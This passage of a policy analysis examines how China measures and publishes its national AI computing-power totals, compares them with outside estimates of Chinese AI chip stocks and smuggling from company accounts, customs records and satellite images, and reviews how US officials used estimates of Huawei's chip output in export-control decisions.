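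The most likely explanation is a change in number format. CAICT's 2022 white paper converts AI computing power to 32-bit operations, while its 2025 report labels the 788 EFLOPS as 16-bit. The ministry's 2023 plan also appears to use 32-bit numbers, because it equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, or 200 PFLOPS each. The Tianhe-2A's peak speed is about 100 PFLOPS on 64-bit numbers, so 200 PFLOPS would be its 32-bit speed.

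AI chips can be much more than twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32, because they have special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is rated about 8 times as fast at 16 bits as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the H100 about 15 times. A switch of format could therefore explain the whole jump, though the ministry may also have broadened what it counted at the same time.

The old and new measures soon got mixed up. People's Posts and Telecommunications News wrote that the 748 EFLOPS made up 35 per cent of China's total computing power. That would put the total at about 2,140 EFLOPS, more than seven times the ministry's figure three months earlier. The 35 per cent probably belongs to the old series, since the 2023 plan set it as the target for intelligent computing's share in 2025.

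The same article gives 215.5 EFLOPS for the eight national hubs, the regions where the government wants to concentrate data centres, and describes 80.8 per cent of it as intelligent. That is 174 EFLOPS, nearly twice the old national total but less than a quarter of the new one. A year later, according to CGTN, the hubs held more than 80 per cent of the national total. The hub figure for early 2025 seems to fit neither series, although CAICT printed it in the same paragraph as the 788 EFLOPS.

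The change of format makes it harder to tell whether the government met its target. The 2023 plan aimed for 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, including about 105 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power. The ministry reported 1,590 EFLOPS, nominally fifteen times the intelligent computing target. If the new measure gives figures about eight times as high as the old one, the comparable result is about 200 EFLOPS, which is still nearly twice the target.

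From June 2025, the figures are easier to compare. Xinhua (2026) labels the 2,185 EFLOPS as 16-bit and reports a 177 per cent increase from a year earlier, which matches the 788 EFLOPS of June 2025. But growth was uneven. The total rose by 5 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, doubled in the next six months, and then rose by 18 and 16 per cent in the first two quarters of 2026.

Racks in use increased by only about 27 per cent in the half-year when computing power doubled. Faster chips and fuller racks could explain part of the difference. The government was also connecting data centres to its platforms at the time, so it may have found machines that earlier totals had missed. If so, a foreign analyst who attributed the whole increase to new chips could greatly overestimate imports and smuggling.

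The number format could change again before 2030. In August 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described an 8-bit format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). The ministry's plan does not specify a number format for its target of 9,800 EFLOPS. If officials counted 8-bit operations in 2030, the country could reach the target with about half as many chips as a 16-bit count would require. The current "16-bit" label also does not specify whether officials use dense or sparse speeds.

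### Two totals for June 2026

According to the Internet Info Agency (2026), Hu Jianbo, the director of the National Institute of Data Development, said on 28 August 2026 that the total at the end of June was 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS. That is 10 per cent more than the ministry's total of 2,185 EFLOPS for the same date.

The ministry and the National Data Administration had both reported 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. The March figure in CGTN's report from the data agency's summit in April 2026 also matched the ministry's. A long-standing difference in definitions is therefore unlikely. The simplest explanation is late reporting, since the ministry announced its figure 20 days after the end of June and Hu spoke almost six weeks after that. One of the bodies may also have started counting something new that spring.

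The National Data Administration's July total of 2,450 EFLOPS is closer to Hu's figure. The ministry's total had been growing by about 100 EFLOPS a month, and at that rate it would have reached only about 2,290 by July.

A gap of 10 per cent hardly matters for a rough estimate of China's capacity, but it matters much more for estimates of growth. From the March total of about 1,880, the ministry's June figure implies growth of 16 per cent in three months, while Hu's implies 28 per cent.

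### The comparison with the Top500

In April 2026 The Star reported that the ministry's total for March was more than 6,000 times the combined computing power of China's machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ratio implies that those machines total about 0.3 EFLOPS. The Star also reported that some experts saw signs of a "dark pool" of computing power.

Much of the gap comes from the numerical precision each figure uses. The Top500 ranks machines by their speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, while the ministry counts 16-bit operations. The Star estimates that the 1,882 EFLOPS would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard, which is still roughly 400 to 700 times the listed amount.

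The ranking also requires all parts of a machine to run one benchmark together, and a single failed part can stop the run, as Eadline (2023) explains in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*. National totals involve no such test and usually add up the rated speeds of separate machines, which gives a higher figure than those machines could achieve together.

The remaining gap is mostly due to coverage. The Top500 lists only 500 machines, and Eadline quotes an industry analyst who says that companies such as Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent have AI clusters that could rank high but have not submitted results. In June 2023, the 500 listed machines together reached 5.24 EFLOPS, while China's official total for all computing was 197 EFLOPS. An American total that included the cloud companies would also be far above the combined performance of the American machines on the list.

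China's withdrawal from the ranking widens the gap further. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, said in 2023 that Chinese centres had once taken part enthusiastically but stopped submitting their most advanced machines as political tensions rose and the United States tightened export controls. China's fastest listed machine is below 0.1 EFLOPS, compared with about 1.8 for El Capitan, the fastest American one. If China submitted two machines as fast as El Capitan, its listed total would rise to about 3.9 EFLOPS and the ratio would fall from 6,000 to below 500.

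So China publishes a national total while hiding its leading supercomputers. This makes sense if officials care more about what an entry reveals than about the amount of computing power. A Top500 entry names the site, the manufacturer and usually the processor, and proves what the machine can do. The United States has put several Chinese supercomputing centres on its export blacklist, and a new entry could help it identify further targets, which the national total would not. In the terms used for the American and European cases, China is protecting individual respondents, though more for strategic than commercial reasons, and does not seem to treat the total as sensitive.

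### Why China publishes the total

The best evidence is for planning. The 2023 plan set yearly targets for total computing power and for the share that is intelligent computing power. The 2026 plan makes intelligent computing power one of 13 main indicators and requires continuous monitoring and mid-term and final reviews. The ministry will have to publish the total to show that it has met its public target for 2030.

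Officials also want to avoid wasteful building. The 2023 plan required closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space was in use. CAICT's 2025 report found that the use of AI computing centres varied widely and that those built by local governments, in particular, needed to become more useful. Preventing waste takes detailed local figures, which the government could collect without publishing a national total.

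There is some evidence that officials use the figures to promote investment. CAICT has claimed that each yuan invested in computing power produces 3 to 4 yuan of economic output, and the engineer Wu Hequan repeats the claim in China Daily's report, alongside the ministry's totals. The 2026 plan includes both the target of 9,800 EFLOPS and 3.8 trillion yuan (about $566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). That is hardly more than the 3.7 trillion yuan of the previous five years, so the ministry expects AI computing power to grow sixfold without a matching rise in overall spending. It is unclear whether publishing the total attracts any investment.

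The totals are also a matter of prestige. Chinese officials and state media often give the country's world ranking along with the total, as *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) does with the figure for 2025. CAICT's 2022 white paper ranked countries by their share of the world's computing power and put China first in intelligent computing, with 45 per cent against 28 per cent for the United States. The National Data Administration now claims only second place, which suggests that officials don't simply choose the most flattering comparison.

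Signalling to foreign governments is the motive with the least evidence. A large and growing total could suggest to Washington that export controls have failed, and the switch to 16-bit numbers made the total look much larger. But 16 bits is a normal precision for measuring AI chips' performance, so the switch is weak evidence of this motive. The 2026 plan calls the industry a strategic frontier of international competition, but it explains the target in terms of domestic infrastructure and doesn't mention persuading rivals.

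### What the total leaves out

The total doesn't show what kinds of chips China has. At the H100's dense 16-bit speed, 2,185 EFLOPS equals about 2.2 million H100s, but the same total could come from many more slower chips. The mix matters because chips with the same rated speed can have very different memory and connections. In June 2026, the ministry also counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each, so these alone hold at least 520,000 cards.

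Local reports sometimes give enough detail to estimate performance per chip. People's Posts and Telecommunications News wrote that China Telecom had added 300 AI servers in Wuhan, with a combined 2 EFLOPS. If each server holds eight chips, as is common, each chip runs at about 0.83 PFLOPS. The same article gives 300 PFLOPS for a Huawei system. CAICT says that system has 384 chips, which works out to about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip. If both figures use the same number format, the comparison rules out much slower chips in the Wuhan servers, but it doesn't prove that the chips are Huawei's.

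The total also doesn't show who owns the chips or how heavily they are used. The ministry reports a rack utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent, but a full rack can still be idle. According to CAICT's 2025 report, even good clusters achieve only 40 to 50 per cent of their rated speed in training. An analyst can't tell how much of the total a single AI company could use, or how much is spread over small local centres that couldn't train a frontier model.

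It is also unclear whether the total includes military computing. The ministry's definition covers data centre servers in general and does not specify whether military ones count. None of the six agencies that issued the 2023 plan was a military body, and the armed forces would be unlikely to connect secret machines to a civilian dispatch platform. Even if officials leave out military data centres, the total could include commercial ones that also do work for the military.

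The official total probably excludes capacity abroad, since officials describe it as a figure for China and monitor it through domestic platforms. Both the 2023 and 2026 plans encourage Chinese companies to build computing facilities in other countries, so the excluded capacity could grow. Chinese companies also rent chips overseas, and the smaller rentals would appear in neither China's total nor American licence records.

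## Estimates of China's AI chips made without a registry

Analysts outside China cannot see its monitoring platforms, so they use company accounts, court cases, customs records and satellite images to estimate how many AI chips the country has. Their work shows how much a foreign government can learn without an official total. If that government obtained an official total, it would subtract the analysts' figures from it to learn more.

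### Adding up the supply

The fullest count is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of 2026 articles in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. In one, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally from abroad, smuggled in, bought from domestic makers or rented in other countries. The total was 2.8 million H100e.

| How China gets the chips | Median (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
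|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most certain part of the count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose accounts give a good idea of their sales to China. Nvidia sold Chinese customers about 1.5 million H20s, a chip it designed to comply with American export rules. These H20s add only 224,000 H100e to the count, since each has about 15 per cent of the H100's speed. This understates their value, because the H20 has fast memory and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than the H100 at running models for users.

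Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic computing power, and nine smaller companies made the rest. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are so slow that together they equal only 70,500 H100e. Sales figures for some of the smaller companies stop in mid-2025, so the domestic count may be a little low for the end of that year. On the other hand, it may be too high because it uses the chips' rated speeds, and Zakaria is unsure that Chinese chips reach them.

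Rented chips are the largest category and the hardest to count. Zakaria gave each known project a plausible range, then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered projects. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

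The article suggests that Chinese companies probably can't use these chips for large training runs because of long-distance delays. A reader objected in the comments that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right that delays matter less, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the customer only has to send in the training data and collect the finished model.

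The range for the total appears to run from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the four errors are independent, they will rarely all fall at the same extreme, so a true 90 per cent range would be narrower. But the separate ranges depend heavily on judgement and could be too narrow. ChinaTalk claims confidence only in the order of magnitude.

By these figures, smuggled and rented chips make up 52 per cent of the compute available to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts their share at almost half. An official count of chips in China would leave out the rented ones, so only about 1.82 million H100e of Zakaria's estimate is comparable with such a count.

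### Working back from demand

In the companion article, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing China's AI services and developers need, without using chip sales. His estimate was also 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk reports that the two authors compared results only after they had finished.

The calculation starts with inference. For business customers, Corvino used OpenAI's disclosure in a report that about 200 organisations each process more than a trillion tokens a year, and about 9,000 each process more than 10 billion. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.) These customers therefore process at least 290 trillion tokens a year, which would take about 41,000 H100e running all year if one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour. Corvino added a rough allowance for OpenAI's American competitors, assumed that Chinese businesses use 40 per cent as much as American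 ones, and got 50,000 H100e for China.

Corvino also allowed 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial AI, the least certain of the figures. The roughly 300 million people who use Chinese AI only casually need about 1,000 H100e between them. All inference together needs 237,000 H100e running continuously. Corvino assumed that chips in service are busy 55 per cent of the time, which raises the number to about 431,000.

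Corvino scaled up from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for one model and estimated that all Chinese developers use 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so training requires about 128,000 H100e. Adding the inference chips brings the total to roughly 558,000 H100e.

Corvino then divided this by the share of China's whole fleet that is working at any moment, to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

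| Assumed share of the fleet at work | Implied fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5.6 million |
| 20 per cent | 2.8 million |
| 30 per cent | 1.9 million |

Corvino considers any share from 10 to 30 per cent plausible and chose the middle. Any share between about 12 and 31 per cent would have produced a total within the supply count's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The demand count was therefore unlikely to contradict the supply count, so their near-perfect match is weak confirmation. Corvino estimates that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e, but that is an average over the whole range. Raising the share from 10 to 11 per cent lowers the total by about 500,000.

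The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20 per cent as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests and between training runs. The chips in use would be the 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours spread over a year). Dividing that total of 271,000 by 20 per cent gives a fleet of only 1.4 million.

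The method can also overestimate the number of chips when demand grows quickly, because companies can meet new demand by using idle chips and making their models need less computing power. In Corvino's projections for the end of 2026, the method would imply about 11 million H100e if inference grew fivefold during the year, as global token use has been growing. The ministry's total for June 2026 is equivalent to 2.2 million H100e.

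### Company accounts and ownership

Zakaria took most of the figures for legal purchases and all of those for Huawei from Epoch AI. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the method. For Nvidia, Epoch takes the revenue from AI computing in the company's quarterly accounts, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, for example, which at about $12,000 each is 1.5 million chips.

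In late 2025, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang gave a sales figure that can be used to test Epoch AI's estimates. He said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's method gives revenue of about $126 billion for the same generation, which would be 5 million chips at that price. You et al. think the average price was closer to $30,000, which would make it 4.2 million chips. An outsider can thus get within about a quarter of the true number for a well-documented chip.

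Huawei's chips are harder to count because Epoch AI has to rely on other analysts. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's main AI chips, and the investment firm Bernstein projected 700,000. Epoch AI used 800,000, equal to about 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also been importing the main processor dies and the memory.

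Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' reports and its own studies of large data centres. This works well outside China because a few listed companies own most of the chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about 5 million H100e, three times China's official total for the same date.

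The explorer treats all Chinese customers as a single owner and gives no separate figures for companies such as Alibaba. Outsiders therefore know much more about the chips held by individual American companies than about those held by individual Chinese ones.

Estimates of China's share of the world's compute depend on which chips the analyst counts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Using customs records, it later found that about 10 per cent of the compute added since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States, as summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*. Zakaria's estimate of 2.8 million H100e, more than a third of it rented, would be 14 per cent of a world stock of 20 million. The three estimates for China roughly correspond to legal ownership, location and use, though their dates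 also differ.

### Smuggling estimates from court cases and customs records

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 50 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI reached it by estimating both how many chips left legitimate supply chains and how many went on sale in China.

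The first estimate begins with twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, involving a total of 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 missing. Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of the missing chips having reached China.

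Epoch AI then scales up its estimate to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that journalists and investigators have found 10 to 80 per cent of the total, most likely about 25 per cent. After discounting for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, it reaches a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

Epoch AI estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate for both years combined is 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI's final estimate combines this distribution with the one based on court cases and press investigations, giving the latter more weight.

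The public estimates of smuggling are not very independent of one another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Zakaria started from that number, and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from the same study. New evidence can also change the estimates considerably. After news of the Supermicro case broke, Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

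Confusing chip counts with H100e also distorts comparisons. Zakaria counted the think tank's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, although some were older and slower than the H100. Epoch AI puts the same study's estimate at about 103,000 H100e. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That figure looks like Zakaria's 452,000, but it counts chips, so it is more comparable to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips. Those chips equal about 660,000 H100e because many were newer and faster than the H100.

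Customs records provide a way to check smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. Some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, though, which would make the number lower.

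The Chinese records are useful because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States restricts, so importers have less reason to disguise them on arrival. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find a far larger mismatch with Taiwan's records: China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. They explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. By the same logic, some of the Malaysian gap could come from servers that went from Malaysia to China through a third country.

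Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia are AI servers, because they cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary ones. SemiAnalysis also estimates, using a private model of the chip trade, that restricted Nvidia chips draw more than 1.5 GW in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into as many as 1.5 million chips.

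If the 1.5 GW refers to computing equipment alone, it equals about 1 million H100e for H100s or 1.8 million for GB200s, using Epoch AI's wattages. Both numbers are well above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. But SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year after the period Epoch AI covers, and most of the increase could have happened in between. Outsiders can't check SemiAnalysis's calculation without its data.

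### Satellite images of a Huawei data centre

Satellite images can confirm that a large data centre exists and is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. Epoch AI's analysts use the cooling equipment on each building to estimate how much electrical power the building can support. They then convert that estimate into a number of chips, using company disclosures and the efficiency of the chip models Huawei had available.

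One building was running by June 2025, with 42 MW of IT capacity and about 19,000 H100e. By August 2026 three were running, with 170 MW and 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI judged that the buildings were in use because coloured blurs on the cooling fans indicated movement and, in one case, because cars were parked outside.

The power estimate is more reliable than the chip count because the images can't show what is inside the racks. Epoch AI's figures imply 2.1 kW per H100e, which reflects the lower efficiency of Huawei's chips. The same 170 MW would support about 117,000 H100s. An analyst who misidentified the chips could therefore misjudge the site's computing power by nearly half, even if they read the cooling perfectly.

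Horinger is a large site by Chinese standards but has less than 4 per cent of the computing power in the ministry's June total, so analysts would have to find some 27 sites of that size to account for all of it. Many smaller centres are much harder to recognise from above. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters and describes the data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

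Satellite images have an advantage over official totals because they can show capacity before it comes into use. Epoch AI expects the Horinger campus to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a building now under construction should open.

### Subtracting known chips from the official total

A foreign analyst could combine these estimates with China's official total to estimate chip smuggling. The analyst would convert the official total into H100e, then subtract legal imports and domestic production. If every figure were exact and covered the same chips, the remainder would be the smuggled chips. This calculation uses figures from both ChinaTalk and the ministry, but neither source makes it.

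China reported 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. At 0.989 PFLOPS per H100, that is about 1.61 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Zakaria's estimates for legal imports and domestic chips add up to 1.37 million, which leaves 0.24 million, about half of Zakaria's median estimate for smuggling and below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

| Official total used | In H100e | After subtracting 1,367,000 |
|---|---|---|
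| End of 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS | 1,608,000 | 241,000 |
| March 2026, 1,882 EFLOPS | 1,903,000 | 536,000 |
| June 2026, 2,185 EFLOPS (ministry) | 2,209,000 | 842,000 |
| June 2026, 2,400 EFLOPS (National Institute of Data Development) | 2,427,000 | 1,060,000 |
| End of 2025, if officials used sparse speeds | 803,000 | −564,000 |

Using the March total more than doubles the remainder, to about 0.54 million, but Zakaria's figures mostly cover chips sold by the end of 2025. At its 2025 rate, Huawei would have made about 130,000 more H100e between January and March. That could explain nearly half of the rise in the official total without any smuggling, and older machines newly added to the count could explain more.

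The number format could change the answer even more. If the ministry's 16-bit figures are sparse speeds, the total for the end of 2025 would be 0.80 million H100e, less than China's legal imports and domestic chips combined. The implied number of smuggled chips would then be negative, which is impossible, so officials probably used dense speeds or left out a large part of the fleet.

Coverage also differs, because Zakaria counted chips sold while the ministry counts capacity in data centres. If a tenth of the 1.37 million had failed or were still in boxes at the end of 2025, the remainder would rise from 0.24 to 0.38 million. A much bigger discrepancy has since built up in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 Nvidia H200s are waiting for shipment to the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so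 these chips equal about 600,000 H100e. An analyst who treated them as imports would subtract far too much, unless the official total already includes them.

Even a perfect official total would not remove the uncertainty in the other figures. Subtracting legal imports and domestic production from the total leaves a remainder of between −0.06 and 0.65 million for the end of 2025, depending on where the true values fall in Zakaria's ranges. If the Commerce Department's figure for Huawei were right, domestic output would be much lower and the remainder would be about 0.6 million.

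The same subtraction can be used to estimate domestic production instead. Using Zakaria's estimate of smuggling, an analyst would get 0.69 million H100e for China's own chips, and using Epoch AI's median would give 0.49 million. Both are well below Zakaria's direct estimate of 0.90 million. The official total limits the sum of smuggled and domestic chips, but the analyst needs a good estimate of one to find the other.

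The total is more useful for testing extreme estimates. If smuggling had reached the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, China would have had nearly 3 million H100e on its soil. Either there was much less smuggling than that, or the official total missed almost half of the country's chips. A government that publishes a total therefore reveals something about smuggling, though not enough for a reliable estimate.

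### What a registry would add

Open sources already show roughly how much AI computing power is in China. If Zakaria's ranges are right, the chips on Chinese soil at the end of 2025 totaled between 1.1 and 3.0 million H100e. Even the top of that range is far below Google's 5 million. A foreign government can be confident from these estimates that China is well behind the United States, but it can't tell whether smuggling is growing or shrinking from year to year.

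A complete and verified registry of chips in China would replace that range with a single number. It would remove about 60 per cent of the width of ChinaTalk's overall range, and nearly all the remaining width would come from rented chips abroad. It would narrow estimates of smuggled chips less. Zakaria's range for smuggled chips is now about 1.15 million H100e wide, and even with an exact total, uncertainty about legal imports and domestic production would leave it up to about 0.7 million wide.

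A breakdown by chip model would reveal far more than a single total. American rules have never allowed exports of Nvidia's B200 to China, so every B200 in a Chinese registry would have arrived illegally, and there would be no legal imports to subtract. The number of Huawei chips would show how many the company had produced and sold at home.

Information about China's domestic chip production is especially valuable to a rival because forecasts depend so much on it. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, estimates that if Washington enforces strict controls, the United States would have between 5 and 17 times as much compute by 2030 as Chinese firms could use. The range reflects uncertainty about how fast China will expand its own chip production.

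Open sources can still identify individual buyers, which can be more useful for enforcement than another estimate of the national total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, used government records to find that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The number is tiny, but the records identify buyers, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry.

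Chips rented abroad would be the remaining gap. The cloud companies that own them know much more about their customers than any outside analyst does. ChinaTalk therefore calls on the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers, including those served from data centres in Southeast Asia.

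## How officials use estimates of Chinese chip capacity

American officials make their own estimates of Chinese chip output, and some have become public during arguments over what Nvidia may sell to China. Most cover one year's production at Huawei rather than a national total. In June 2025 the Trump administration estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and used the figure to defend export controls. Six months later, officials reportedly believed the company could make "a few million" in 2026, and the administration used that estimate to justify relaxing the controls.

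### Two estimates six months apart

The Commerce Department was already defending its controls this way in 2023. Thea Kendler, then an assistant secretary, told a House panel that Huawei might not be able to make enough of its new phone chip and that the controls were "meaningful in slowing" China, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Slashdot's *US Officials Doubt the Performance of Huawei's Advanced Chip*.

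In early June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). The figure can't really have included phone chips, because Huawei sells millions of phones.

On 12 June, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether an estimate of Huawei's chip output was the government's formal one and which chips it covered. Kessler replied that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips would be "at or below 200,000" in 2025, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned against "a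 false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly.

The much higher figure comes from Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), which relied on one anonymous person familiar with the White House's deliberations.

| Date | Source | Figure | Stated basis | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | Lutnick | About 200,000 advanced Chinese chips | None in press accounts | Keeping export controls |
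| 12 June 2025 | Kessler, to Congress | At most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 | "Our assessment" | Keeping controls, and selling American chips to other countries |
| December 2025 | One anonymous person | "A few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026 | A conclusion by US officials | Selling the H200 to China |

The estimates may have counted different things. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and stacks of fast memory, and Huawei can run short of either. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because export controls had restricted its supply of memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a much higher theoretical limit of tens of millions of dies a year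 if SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, used all its advanced production lines for Ascend. An official could therefore get 200,000 by counting finished chips and several million by counting what the factories could make.

Huawei itself reportedly planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Officials could have had secret evidence that the company would make many more, but they have not published it. Zafar's account of Kessler's testimony gives no method for the lower figure either. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, White House spokesman Kush Desai responded to Bloomberg's report of the higher figure by saying the administration wanted to ensure "the dominance of the American tech stack", which neither confirms nor explains the estimate.

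### The decisions on the H20 and H200

The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, saying the chips were helping China develop AI that harmed American security. It reversed the decision in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Huawei and other Chinese companies "already have an equivalent chip", according to a letter of protest from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). The Democrats accused the administration of misleading the public in either April or July. Bessent had also called the restriction a "negotiating chip" in trade talks, although Kessler had testified in June that controls were based on national security and foreign policy.

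A Huawei chip equivalent to the H20 can replace it only if Huawei can make enough. The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips equals about 130,000 H100e at Epoch AI's ratings, while the H20s that Chinese customers have bought equal 224,000 H100e. The estimate therefore suggested that Huawei would struggle to replace the H20 that year.

In deciding whether to allow H200 sales to China, officials considered both the performance of Huawei's chips and how many it could make. Bloomberg's source said they had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 of Nvidia's newest chips. Because Huawei also appeared set to produce millions of 910Cs, they concluded that selling the older H200 carried less risk. They also hoped the sales would encourage Chinese developers to build on American technology, and they expected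 American customers to keep an 18-month lead because Nvidia's latest chips would not be sold in China.

China was less receptive than they had hoped. Within days, White House AI adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal of H20s as a negotiating tactic, reasoning that a country so short of computing power could use any chips it was offered.

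IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 export rule could have allowed up to a million chips. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reports that officials later discussed a limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company. In July, Kessler told Congress that the bureau had approved licences worth about $10 billion but that "very few" H200s had been shipped, according to Legis1, a congressional news service.

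Outsiders can use Nvidia's accounts to roughly estimate a quantity that Kessler left vague. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipments without explanation. Jensen Huang's earlier sales figures imply a price of about $25,000 a chip. At that price, the sales amount to about 96,000 chips, and the licences would cover about 400,000. The sales may have included other equipment, however.

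### Opposite conclusions from Huawei's output

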